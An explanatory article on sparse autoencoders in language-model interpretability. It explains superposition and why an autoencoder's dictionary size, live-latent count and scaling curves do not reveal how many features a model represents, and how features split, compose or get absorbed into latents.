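# Sparse autoencoder dictionary size and the number of features in a model

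## Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. It rebuilds each internal state of the larger network as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list it has learned, called a dictionary. The length of this list, the dictionary size, can run to tens of millions, and people often quote it as if it counted something inside the model. For example, OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) reported that the company had used the method to "find 16 million features in GPT‑4", but its researchers had chosen that number as the dictionary size before training the autoencoder. The same post gives a reason to doubt that GPT‑4 has sixteen million features, since it estimates that a full map of the concepts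 in a frontier model might take billions or trillions.

### Features as directions

A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens. At each token, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers, its activations, and the length d of that list is the layer's width. A list of d numbers is also a point, or vector, in a space of d dimensions. Much of the research on the insides of neural networks rests on the hypothesis that meaningful properties of the input correspond to directions in this space. A feature, in the sense that matters here, is a property of the input that the network represents and may compute with: that the text is in French, for instance, or that it mentions a dog. If there are F features with values f₁ to f_F, and each has a single direction w₁ to w_F, the activation vector is

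h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_F w_F

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that only the step from feature values to activations has to be linear; a feature's value can be a nonlinear function of the text. They also consider three working definitions of a feature without committing to any, though they lean towards counting whatever a sufficiently large network would give a neuron of its own. Without a settled definition, any count of features is also imprecise.

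A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. It has room for far more that are nearly at right angles, and a network can exploit this by representing more features than it has dimensions, with directions that overlap. This is superposition, and its price is interference. Suppose each direction has length one, and someone reads feature i with a linear readout, meaning a weighted sum of the activations, using the entries of wᵢ as the weights. The result is

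wᵢ · h = fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ, summed over every other feature j

The first term is the desired value. The sum is the interference, which is unwanted signal from other active features whose directions overlap with wᵢ. The interference vanishes when those features are off, so superposition is worthwhile when features are sparse, meaning that each is off on most inputs.

Overlap alone does not make a usable code, since directions can overlap so much that the values cannot be recovered. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), therefore adopts a definition that also requires a single decoder to be able to recover every feature in the set to within a stated tolerance. A very small example shows how much then depends on the decoder.

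### Two features in one dimension

Let f₁ and f₂ be independent on/off features, each equal to 1 with a small probability p and otherwise 0. One dimension can hold both if they point in opposite directions:

h = f₁ − f₂

One way to decode h uses the ReLU, a nonlinear function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. It estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). The best linear decoder instead estimates f₁ as p + h/2 and f₂ as p − h/2.

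| f₁, f₂ | Probability | h | ReLU estimates of f₁, f₂ | Linear estimate of f₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 | p |
| 1, 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 | p + ½ |
| 0, 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 | p − ½ |
| 1, 1 | p² | 0 | 0, 0 | p |

The ReLU decoder fails only when both features are on, because they cancel and the decoder outputs zero for both. Each feature has an expected squared error of p² and a variance of p(1 − p), so the share of variance left unexplained is p/(1 − p). This share is about 1 per cent for features that are on one time in a hundred, and it shrinks towards zero as the features get rarer.

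The linear decoder does no better when the features are rare. Each feature contributes half the variance of h, so the best linear estimate explains exactly half the variance of each feature, whatever p is. Yet both features are almost perfectly recoverable here, which illustrates Shi and colleagues' warning that a poor score from a linear readout does not prove that a feature is missing from the activations.

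When features are rare, sharing the dimension gives a lower expected error than dedicating it to one feature. If the network gives the whole dimension to f₁ and always outputs 0 for f₂, the total expected error is p. Sharing gives an error of 2p², which is lower whenever p is under one half. If the network outputs the average of f₂ instead of 0, the error of the dedicated scheme drops to p(1 − p), and sharing is better only when p is under one third.

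Elhage and colleagues tested whether ordinary training finds such arrangements. They generated artificial inputs made of F features, each zero with a chosen probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, and trained a network to compress them into d dimensions and reconstruct them. They weighted each feature's error by an assigned importance. With twenty features and five dimensions, a linear network always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. A network with a ReLU at its output did the same when features were dense. As the features became sparser, it began to pack in extra ones, starting with the less important, and first placed them in opposite pairs like the one above. In a larger run, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the features formed regular shapes, including pairs that share one dimension and triangles and pentagons that fit three and five features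 into two dimensions. The networks also learned small negative offsets that let the ReLU cut off weak positive interference. With two features and one dimension, the switch between dropping a feature and packing it in was abrupt.

Counting features is easy in these toy models. The column of weights for a feature has a length near one if the network represents the feature and near zero if it does not, so the sum of the squared lengths is roughly the number of features represented. But this works because the experimenters defined the features themselves. Features whose generating directions are known are called ground-truth features, and a trained language model does not come with any.

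Whether real networks use superposition in the same way is less settled than it was. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what carries over to them. Part of the early evidence was the polysemantic neuron, which responds to unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe one in a small language model that fired for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. But rotating perpendicular feature directions also makes neurons respond to several features, even though the directions don't overlap. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata argues that the field misread its classic examples. He argues that architectural faults and weak tools made neurons in the image model InceptionV1 look muddled, and that with later architectural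 improvements 99 to 100 per cent of last-layer neurons became easy to interpret. For language models, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, likewise describe neurons as sparse units that short descriptions can capture. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions nearly intact. As models grow, the share of neurons needed falls but the number rises, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

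OpenAI and Anthropic trained their largest dictionaries on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than a layer has neurons, and it collects the output of all the layers before it. Even if every neuron represented exactly one feature, the neurons' output directions would outnumber the stream's dimensions, so some would have to overlap and superposition would remain.

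### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover the list of active features from h without being given the feature directions. There are more unknowns than measurements, so this can work only if few features are active at once. The autoencoder processes each activation vector as follows.

The encoder subtracts a learned offset b from h and multiplies the result by a learned matrix, which yields M scores, one for each latent. A latent is one unit of the autoencoder together with its learned direction, and the dictionary size M is the number of latents. Many papers call latents "features", which causes much of the confusion over counting features. A researcher still has to show whether a latent matches a feature of the model.

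A sparsity rule then makes most of the scores zero. In the older design, which Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder adds a second offset c and applies a ReLU:

z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b) + c)

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the technical paper behind OpenAI's announcement, used a rule called TopK instead. It keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to zero. In both designs the decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, each scaled by its score:

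ĥ = W_dec z + b

The columns of W_dec are the latents' directions. They form what one may call a reconstructive latent dictionary, a set of directions that training judges by how well sparse combinations of them rebuild activations. Training adjusts all the weights to lower a loss, which for the ReLU design is

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_M)

The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, and λ sets its strength. Researchers would like to penalise L0, the number of latents active on an input, but L0 changes in whole steps and so provides no useful gradient for training. They penalise the sum of the scores instead. This also pulls every active score towards zero, including the correct ones, an effect called shrinkage. TopK fixes L0 at k, so it needs no penalty and its loss is just the reconstruction error. Neither loss has a term for whether a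 latent means anything, and neither can change M.

The experimenter sets the dictionary size, the sparsity level (through k or λ), the layer, and the kind and amount of training data. Gao and colleagues chose a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT‑4, 16 million latents and 40 billion tokens. The experimenter then measures the reconstruction error, the number of latents that ever fire, and the effect on the model's predictions. Under an L1 penalty, the average L0 is also measured. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports three dictionaries for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, each with an average L0 below 300 per token and at least 65 per cent of the variance explained.

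To measure the effect on predictions, researchers replace h with ĥ and run the rest of the model. With the 16-million-latent dictionary, GPT‑4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. The same dictionary scores 98.2 per cent on an older scale, where removing the activations entirely scores zero. Gao and colleagues distrust that scale because removing the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

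### Four different numbers

Researchers choose the dictionary size of a sparse autoencoder, so it doesn't measure how many features the model has. For example, Anthropic's largest dictionary for Sonnet had 33,554,432 latents, which is 2^25.

The number of live latents is smaller than the dictionary size. The Sonnet and GPT‑4 teams both called a latent dead if it did not activate over 10 million tokens. In the largest Sonnet dictionary, 65 per cent of latents were dead, which left about 12 million live ones. In the GPT‑4 dictionary, only 7 per cent were dead. The live count depends on how the autoencoder was trained as well as on the model. Gao and colleagues initialised the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term to reactivate dead latents. Without these steps, they found that up to 90 per cent of latents died.

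No one knows how many features, F, any large language model represents, and the number of live latents is neither an upper nor a lower bound on F. One feature can occupy several latents. For example, a single San Francisco latent in the smallest Sonnet dictionary split into eleven more specific ones in the largest. Other features have no latent of their own. Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 per cent of them in the largest dictionary. The reconstruction may still contain information about the other boroughs, because several broader latents can together identify a borough. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of F and thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding every feature.

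The last number is how many features the network uses in its computation. An autoencoder is trained only on activations, which carry patterns from the text whether or not later layers use them. Bricken and colleagues checked this by randomly shuffling the weights of their small model and training a dictionary on its activations. They still got latents, many of which fired on a single token such as "span" or "file". Showing that the network uses a feature requires an intervention. When Templeton and colleagues forced on a latent for addition while Sonnet processed code that multiplies 1 by 2, the model output 3. This is good evidence that the model uses that latent, but nobody has such evidence for all 12 million. A count of stored features also doesn't determine how many new features the next layer can compute from them, which has separate limits.

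In 2023, some researchers hoped that these numbers would converge. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an idealised set of "true features" exists, which dictionary learning would return if the dictionary had unlimited size. A smaller dictionary would represent the same features more coarsely, so finding the correct M would matter less. As some support for this, they found that a latent for Arabic script in one model had a correlation of 0.91 with a latent in a second model trained from a different random start. However, reconstruction quality can't show when a dictionary is large enough. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by scattering latents densely through the space, yet reveal no structure. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*,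 restated the hope as a search for units that are unique, complete and indivisible, and tested it on dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents for the small model GPT‑2. The larger dictionaries held information that the smaller ones lacked, and many of their latents were compounds of simpler ones. Leask and colleagues concluded that the choice of dictionary size is subjective, and advised researchers to try several sizes and keep whichever suits the task.

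## What happens to reconstruction error as the dictionary grows

Several teams have measured how the error in reconstructing a layer's activations changes with the dictionary size M, mainly to learn how large a dictionary to train. The error falls smoothly as M grows. If the layer held a fixed number of features, one might expect the error to stop falling once every feature had a latent, but the measured curves have no such stopping point. A smooth fall is compatible with very different numbers of features.

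### How a scaling study works

The researcher chooses one language model, layer and source of text, then trains many autoencoders on the same activations, covering a grid of dictionary sizes M and sparsity levels k. They record each autoencoder's reconstruction error, fit a formula to the errors, and use it to predict the error at sizes nobody has trained.

Researchers usually divide the squared error by the error of always guessing the average activation. The result is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for a reconstruction no better than the average. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports 0.23 for a public dictionary of 16,384 latents, about 38 of them active per token, on layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. A dictionary of the same size with about 76 active latents scores 0.19.

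Training length also affects the curve. Gao and colleagues trained two series of autoencoders on GPT‑4. In one, they looked for the lowest error they could reach with a given amount of compute, whether or not the error was still improving. In the other, they trained each autoencoder until its error stopped improving. The number of tokens this took grew roughly as M^0.65, and the compute per token grows in proportion to M, so a dictionary ten times as large needs about 45 times as much compute. Training the 16-million-latent dictionary this way would have taken too much compute, so the team left it out of the second series. The law below therefore comes from dictionaries with fewer than a million latents.

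### The joint law for dictionary size and sparsity

The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to the finished runs has the form

L(M, k) = A(k) M^(−α(k)) + B(k)

Here L is the fraction of variance unexplained. The term A(k) M^(−α(k)) is the reducible error, the part that a larger dictionary removes. A(k) sets its overall size, and the exponent α(k) sets how quickly it shrinks. B(k) is the error floor, the part that the formula predicts will remain however large M becomes. All three depend on the sparsity level. For GPT‑4 the fitted values work out as

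A(k) = 0.61 k^0.26

α(k) = 0.017 + 0.042 ln k

B(k) = 0.27 k^(−0.085)

Putting numbers into the formula gives the following predictions. The last column is an extrapolation well beyond the runs behind the fit.

| k | α(k) | Floor B(k) | L at M = 16,384 | L at M = 131,072 | L at M = 16.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 128 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

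The exponents are small, so error falls slowly as the dictionary grows. With 32 active latents, doubling the dictionary removes about 11 per cent of the reducible error, and halving that error takes a dictionary about 71 times as large. With 128 active latents, doubling the dictionary removes 14 per cent, and halving the error takes a dictionary 23 times as large. Extra latents help more when more can be active at once. The formula applies only while the number of active latents, k, is small compared with the width d, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches d.

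The floor surprised the team because a large enough autoencoder can reconstruct any activations exactly, but the formula fit much better with a floor. They suspect that some of the activation is unstructured noise. The size of the floor is uncertain. Their fit of error against compute has a floor of 0.09, while the joint law gives 0.16 even at k = 512, the largest k in the fit. Both values come from extrapolating far beyond the data.

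Leaving the floor out distorts the exponent. On logarithmic axes, a straight line through the first two errors in the k = 32 row would give an exponent of 0.09 instead of 0.16. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *The Geometric Wall* when they fitted the law to 844 public dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models. Most layers had only two dictionary sizes, too few to separate the floor from the slope. They also note that the original law is based on a single layer of GPT‑4, and their own exponents differ from layer to layer.

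### What the curve reveals about the number of features

A simple model helps to show what a power law can and can't reveal. Suppose that each feature accounts for its own share of the variance, that one latent captures one feature completely, and that a dictionary of size M captures the M features with the largest shares. Rank the features by share, and let the i-th one contribute

vᵢ = c i^−(1+a), with a > 0

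The error is the total contribution of the features that the dictionary misses. For large M an integral approximates the sum:

error(M) = Σ vᵢ over i > M ≈ ∫ c x^−(1+a) dx from M to infinity = (c/a) M^(−a)

This is a power law with exponent a. If a = 0.5, doubling M multiplies the error by 2^(−0.5), or about 0.71, which is a cut of about 29 per cent. The exponent describes how quickly the contributions shrink down the list. It can't be a count of features, because the list in this calculation is infinite.

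Now let the list end at feature F. The sum stops there, and the error becomes

error(M) ≈ (c/a) M^(−a) − (c/a) F^(−a) for M below F, and 0 from M = F onwards

If no dictionary can capture some further part of the variance, B₀, that part adds to the error in both cases. Below F, the curve then has exactly the shape of the fitted law, with a constant term equal to B₀ − (c/a) F^(−a). A fit gives only the total value of this constant, not its two parts, so even a perfect fit to dictionaries smaller than F does not determine F. The curve reveals F only when M reaches it and the error abruptly stops falling.

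If the model instead had F equally important features, each latent would reduce the error by the same amount, and a dictionary of M latents would leave a fraction 1 − M/F of the variance unexplained. A dictionary of F/2 latents would leave half the variance unexplained, and doubling it would explain the rest. On logarithmic axes, the error curve would stay nearly level, fall steeply as M approached F, and then bend sharply at M = F.

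The published curves for large models have no bend of this kind. The GPT‑4 errors flatten gradually as the floor makes up more of the remaining error. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found that the training loss fell roughly as a power law in compute over the whole range they tested. Equal importance therefore describes the features of both models poorly. If the features were equally important, the curves would bend if the list of features ended within the tested range, and the dictionaries would have left nearly all the variance unexplained if it ran far beyond that range. A long list of features with ever smaller contributions fits much better, but the curves don't show where it ends.

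The fitted exponent also seems to depend on the autoencoder, not just on the model's features. In the simple model, a feature's contribution doesn't depend on how the autoencoder works, but the GPT‑4 exponent rises with k. Gao and colleagues also found that, at the same sparsity, error falls more steeply with M for autoencoders using their TopK rule than for the older ReLU design.

The error falls as the dictionary grows even when there are no features to find. When the same team trained autoencoders on random Gaussian vectors with 768 dimensions, the error still followed a power law, with an exponent of 0.04. For activations from GPT‑2 small, which also have 768 dimensions, the exponent was about 0.26. Doubling M therefore removes about 3 per cent of the reducible error for noise and 16 per cent for the language model. The difference is good evidence that real activations have structure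 a dictionary can exploit, but it doesn't show how many parts that structure has.

Noise becomes easier to reconstruct as the dictionary grows because a larger dictionary offers more combinations of latents. With 32 active latents, the choice of which ones fire can carry about 330 bits of information when the dictionary size M is 16,384 and about 650 bits when M is 16.8 million. Gao and colleagues cite this looser limit on information as a reason that comparing errors across dictionary sizes is unfair.

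### Whether other measures improve along with the error

A dictionary is meant to provide useful latents, so Gao and colleagues also measured quality in ways that don't depend on reconstruction error. Most of these measures improved as the dictionary size M grew, but some did not change in step with reconstruction error when something other than M changed.

Reconstruction error most closely matched the effect on the model's predictions. When only the dictionary size changed, the amount by which substituting the reconstruction worsened predictions followed a clean power law in the error. The match is weaker across autoencoder designs, since TopK autoencoders worsened predictions less than other kinds with the same error. It also fails at the first token of a text. In most layers of GPT‑2 small, activations there are more than ten times as large as elsewhere and very easy to reconstruct, yet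 replacing them with the reconstruction hurts predictions more than at other positions.

The team tested for features they expected a good dictionary to contain, using 61 yes-or-no tasks such as recognising a language or deciding whether a named person is a politician. For each task, they tried to predict the answer from one latent at a time and kept the best latent. The average score improved with M, though part of this gain may come simply from having more latents to choose from. Raising k improved the score up to a point and then made it worse. In the 16-million-latent GPT‑4 dictionary, latents that did well on these tasks began to develop only after about 10 billion tokens of training, so an undertrained dictionary can appear to have fewer features than its size suggests. The test also depends on the researchers guessing correctly which features a model is likely to have.

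The third measure was how well a simple explanation predicts when a latent fires. People often judge a latent by the texts that activate it most, which can make an explanation look better than it is. In earlier work, one latent fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every use of "stop" still scored well. Gao and colleagues instead automatically described each latent with short patterns of tokens and wildcards, then measured how many of the latent's activations the patterns matched and how often they matched text where the latent didn't fire. Increasing the number of latents, M, improved both reconstruction and explanations, while increasing the number active at once, k, reduced reconstruction error but made the explanations worse.

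They then ran GPT‑2 small with each latent's value replaced by the one its patterns predicted. In the best case, the model predicted text better than a simple model that looks only at the previous token. This is a weak baseline, and most of what the autoencoder reconstructed remained unexplained. The team also reported that many randomly chosen activations of GPT‑4 latents did not yet fit a single clear meaning.

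Another test switched off one latent at a time and measured how widely the model's predictions changed. Each latent affected the equivalent of 10 to 14 per cent of the possible outputs, compared with 60 per cent for a single coordinate of the residual stream. At k = 512, close to GPT‑2 small's width of 768, many latents fired on a large share of tokens and their effects spread across more outputs.

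### Which concepts get a latent

The Sonnet dictionaries offer a more direct view of what a larger dictionary adds. Templeton and colleagues used scaling laws to divide their compute between latents and training steps. As the budget grew, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. The share of dead latents rose steeply with size:

| Dictionary size M | Dead latents | Live latents (approx.) |
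|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones. Even so, some readers took its size, 34 million latents, as a plausible count of features. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong post, assumes that the number of things a model can learn is proportional to the square of its width. It guesses that Sonnet's width is about 8,200, which gives 67 million, and so calls 34 million reasonable, though it adds that many of the latents were dead. But Anthropic chose the dictionary's size, so the match isn't evidence for either number.

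Templeton and colleagues also asked which concepts had a latent of their own. They took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each concept, they gave Sonnet a short prompt ending with the concept's name, picked the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token, and had Sonnet explain each one. A person then judged whether any explanation was specifically about the concept.

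Whether a concept had a latent depended strongly on how often its name appeared in text like that used to train the dictionaries. Common elements nearly always had one, and rare elements almost never did. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having a latent was similar across the four categories, slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, this was a little less than one mention in 12 million tokens. When the researchers multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of live latents, the results for all three dictionaries fell roughly on one S-shaped curve. They inferred that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

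These results are consistent with a long list of ever smaller contributions. Templeton and colleagues suggest a link to Zipf's law, the common pattern in which the n-th most frequent item is about 1/n times as frequent as the first. Suppose a model had a billion features that followed this law exactly and were equally strong whenever they appeared. A dictionary that captured only the most common million would miss 99.9 per cent of the features but still explain about 68 per cent of the variance. The error would fall more slowly than a power law, because the contributions would shrink as 1/i, which is the case where a = 0.

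The study can't determine whether a concept without a latent is missing from Sonnet or was just too rare in the autoencoder's training text to be learned. That text closely resembled Sonnet's training text, so the same concepts were rare in both. The frequencies came from searching for each name as a separate word, which overcounts names with a second meaning, such as "lead".

### Dictionary sizes in the open suites

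Most researchers use dictionaries that others have trained and published. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released more than 400 dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models, or more than 2,000 counting versions that differ only in sparsity. Each has between 16,384 and about a million latents. The 400 or so contain more than 30 million latents in total, but that total combines dictionaries of different sizes for different places in different models, and the researchers warn that many of the latents probably overlap.

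Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 to 524,288 latents on one layer in each of two models, doubling the size at each step. Wider dictionaries gave better reconstructions at the same sparsity, and most of their latents fired more rarely. They doubted that the extra latents always represent new features. In a wide dictionary, the sparsity penalty may favor giving a frequent combination of existing features its own latent, since one active latent then replaces two.

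In the later suites, the choice of dictionary size depends little on any estimate of how many features a model has. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) offers the same four residual-stream sizes, from 16k to 1m latents, for every Gemma 3 model from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Yet when Gao and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the GPT‑4 family, the larger ones needed more latents to reach the same error. On the 1B model, McDougall and colleagues found that wider dictionaries reconstructed better without much change in how interpretable their latents were. The model card for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* nevertheless generally recommends 64k or 256k latents rather than the widest dictionary.

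*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, covers seven models with dictionaries of 32K to 128K latents, each 16 or 64 times the model's width d. A model with 1.7 billion parameters and one with 30 billion both have a width of 2,048, so both get a 32K dictionary, though the larger model also gets a 128K one. The team reports a negligible number of dead latents in almost all of these dictionaries, so the number of live latents nearly equals the chosen multiple of d.

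Errors from different suites don't belong on a single scaling curve. A comparison in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that the suites differ in the models they cover, their training text, and the rule that makes the latents sparse. Even within the first Gemma suite, the smallest dictionaries were trained on 4 billion tokens and the largest on 16 billion.

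### Whether a wider dictionary is more useful

A researcher with a particular task may care less about reconstruction error than about whether extra latents help with it. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, tested this for unlearning, which means making a model lose specific knowledge while keeping the rest. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and three sizes of GPT‑2 on a benchmark of questions about invented authors, so that they knew exactly what each model had to forget. They then trained ReLU autoencoders with 4K to 64K latents on every layer.

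To make a model forget one author, the researchers found the latents that fired more strongly on questions about that author than on questions about the others. They turned down between 50 and 500 of these while the model ran, reducing the most specific ones the most. Their main measure, selectivity, is the rise in prediction loss on the author to be forgotten divided by the rise on the authors to be kept. A value above 1 means the loss rises more on the author to be forgotten. They also measured the overlap between the live latents active on the two groups of questions, where 1 means the same latents are active on both.

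| Model | Width d | Selectivity, 4K | Selectivity, 16K | Selectivity, 64K | Overlap, 4K | Overlap, 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑2 Small | 768 | 2.34 | 2.17 | 2.03 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| GPT‑2 Medium | 1,024 | 2.55 | 2.62 | 3.48 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| GPT‑2 Large | 1,280 | 1.08 | 4.32 | 5.52 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 3.08 | 4.35 | 6.06 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

Wider dictionaries helped a great deal in the two largest models and slightly hurt in the smallest. The gain for GPT‑2 Medium is uncertain because its score at 64K has a margin of error of 0.86. The ratio of dictionary size to model width (M/d) doesn't fully explain the difference between models. GPT‑2 Small did not improve beyond 4K, about five times its width, whereas Llama was still improving at 64K, 32 times its width.

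Hatua and colleagues suggest that a wider dictionary helps when it separates the latents for the two groups of questions. The overlap figures support this only loosely. In GPT‑2 Large, selectivity rose from 1.10 to 4.32 between 8K and 16K, while the overlap fell only from 0.89 to 0.87. Some of the gain may come from the design of the intervention, since turning down 500 latents affects 12 per cent of a 4K dictionary but less than 1 per cent of a 64K one. Selectivity is also a ratio, so two very small changes can produce a high value even if the model has forgotten little.

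The dictionary size that works best for a task doesn't measure how many features the model has. On GPT‑2 Small, a dictionary with 4K latents did at least as well as any larger one, even though Leask and colleagues found that larger dictionaries for that model hold information that smaller ones lack.

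## How one feature becomes several latents, or none

The number of live latents would equal the number of features in a layer if each feature had exactly one latent, but the training loss can often fall further when several latents split one feature or one latent combines several features. A larger dictionary reduces some of these mismatches and makes others worse.

### Splitting

Splitting occurs when a wider dictionary has several specific latents in place of one general latent. Bricken and colleagues saw it in dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, all trained on the same layer of 512 neurons in a small language model. The smallest dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A dictionary of 4,096 latents had three, and one of 16,384 had many more. Splitting can lower the loss because a latent that specialises in one context can reconstruct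 the activations there more accurately than a general latent, and still only one latent has to be active. The new latents have similar directions, and each covers some of the contexts that the general latent covered.

Bricken and colleagues think the finer latents match finer features that the model really has. Of the three base64 latents, one fired mostly on letters and one on digits. The third responded to base64 strings that decode to readable text, a pattern the researchers didn't see at first. The letter and digit latents predicted much the same next tokens, except that the digit latent made another digit much less likely. The tokenizer would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token, so the model has a reason to treat digits separately. Similarly, the smallest dictionary had a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose, which made words like "denominator" and "remainder"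 more likely to follow. The dictionary of 16,384 latents had a version for machine-learning text that favoured "dataset" and "classifier".

Splitting also explained some latents that had looked like mistakes. Small dictionaries had many latents that fired on every instance of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. They looked like mistakes because the model doesn't need this layer to respond to one token in a fixed way. In larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found many latents for "P", each with its own context and effect on predictions, which the coarse latent had blended together.

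However, the loss can favour splitting a feature even when it has no finer parts to find. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues, who generated points in 100 dimensions from two round clusters, so there were two true features. For sparsity penalty weights up to about 7, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss (reconstruction error plus sparsity penalty) than the best dictionary of two. In GPT‑2 small, Makelov and colleagues also found at least ten latents that split a single two-valued attribute, the position of a name in a sentence-completion task. These latents fired on small, mostly separate sets of prompts with no evident theme.

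The base64 and "the" latents are good evidence that some splits follow distinctions the model makes, but they don't show whether the thousands of unexamined splits do too. Shi and colleagues found no study that used interventions to show that the GPT‑2 latents play distinct roles. Counting the latents in a cluster therefore doesn't give the number of finer features.

### Composition

Bricken and colleagues noticed that some of the finer latents in larger dictionaries correspond to two or more coarse latents in smaller ones, so the latents don't form a simple tree. One likely reason is composition, in which a combination of features gets its own latent. Lieberum and colleagues suspected this effect in wide dictionaries.

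Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. Nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", can describe the same inputs with only one active. If the six feature directions have length one and are at right angles, the six-latent dictionary has an L1 penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 for each input. A "blue square" latent has to produce a vector of length √2, so its penalty is only about 1.41, and the reconstruction is just as good. TopK has no L1 penalty, but the dictionary can use the spare active latent to reduce the error elsewhere.

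The network still represents six features, but the dictionary with the lower loss has nine latents. The gap widens quickly as the lists get longer. Ten colours and ten shapes make 20 features and 100 combinations. A narrow dictionary has too few latents for the combinations, so composition gets worse as M grows. Composition can occur even when colour and shape are completely independent.

### Absorption

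Absorption affects features that form a hierarchy, in which a child feature is on only when its parent is. For example, "starts with S" is a parent of "the word *short*". Suppose the parent is on for 10 per cent of tokens and the child for 2 per cent. In a faithful pair of latents, each latent represents one feature. In an absorbing pair, the child latent's direction is the sum of the two features' directions, and the parent latent stays off whenever the child is on, so it is on for only 8 per cent of tokens.

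| Features on | Share of tokens | Active latents, faithful pair | Active latents, absorbing pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.90 | none | none |
| Parent only | 0.08 | parent | parent |
| Parent and child | 0.02 | parent and child | child |
| Average number active | | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Both pairs rebuild the activations perfectly, but the absorbing pair has fewer active latents. A loss with a sparsity penalty is therefore lower for the pair that misrepresents the features.

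Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, proved that training can move from the faithful pair to the absorbing one in small steps, each of which lowers the loss. Let w₁ and w₂ be the parent's and child's directions, at right angles and of length one, and let δ measure the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The parent latent's encoder takes the readout along w₁ − δw₂, and its decoder direction is w₁. The child latent's encoder reads along w₂, and its decoder direction is w₂ + δw₁. When both features are on, the parent latent has a score of 1 − δ and the child latent a score of 1, so the reconstruction is

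(1 − δ)w₁ + (w₂ + δw₁) = w₁ + w₂

This is exact for every δ. The average L1 penalty, before multiplying by λ, is

0.08 × 1 + 0.02 × (2 − δ) = 0.12 − 0.02δ

The penalty falls steadily as δ rises, but the number of active latents drops only at δ = 1, when the parent latent stops activating on the child's tokens.

Shi and colleagues point out that the proof compares only the pairs in this family, so it doesn't show that absorption gives the lowest possible loss. The proof also lets the child latent's direction grow longer than one, whereas many autoencoders fix the length. Absorption still lowers the average penalty when the length is fixed at one. The child latent's score rises to √2, but the average penalty at δ = 1 is about 0.108, which is below 0.12.

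A parent feature can lose its latent entirely if enough of its children have latents of their own. Suppose five children, each on for 2 per cent of tokens and never together, cover all the parent's occurrences. Six faithful latents, one for each feature, would average 0.20 active per token. Five absorbing latents, each representing a child and the parent together, would average 0.10, and the parent's own latent would never fire. A wider dictionary has latents for more children, so it creates more opportunities for absorption.

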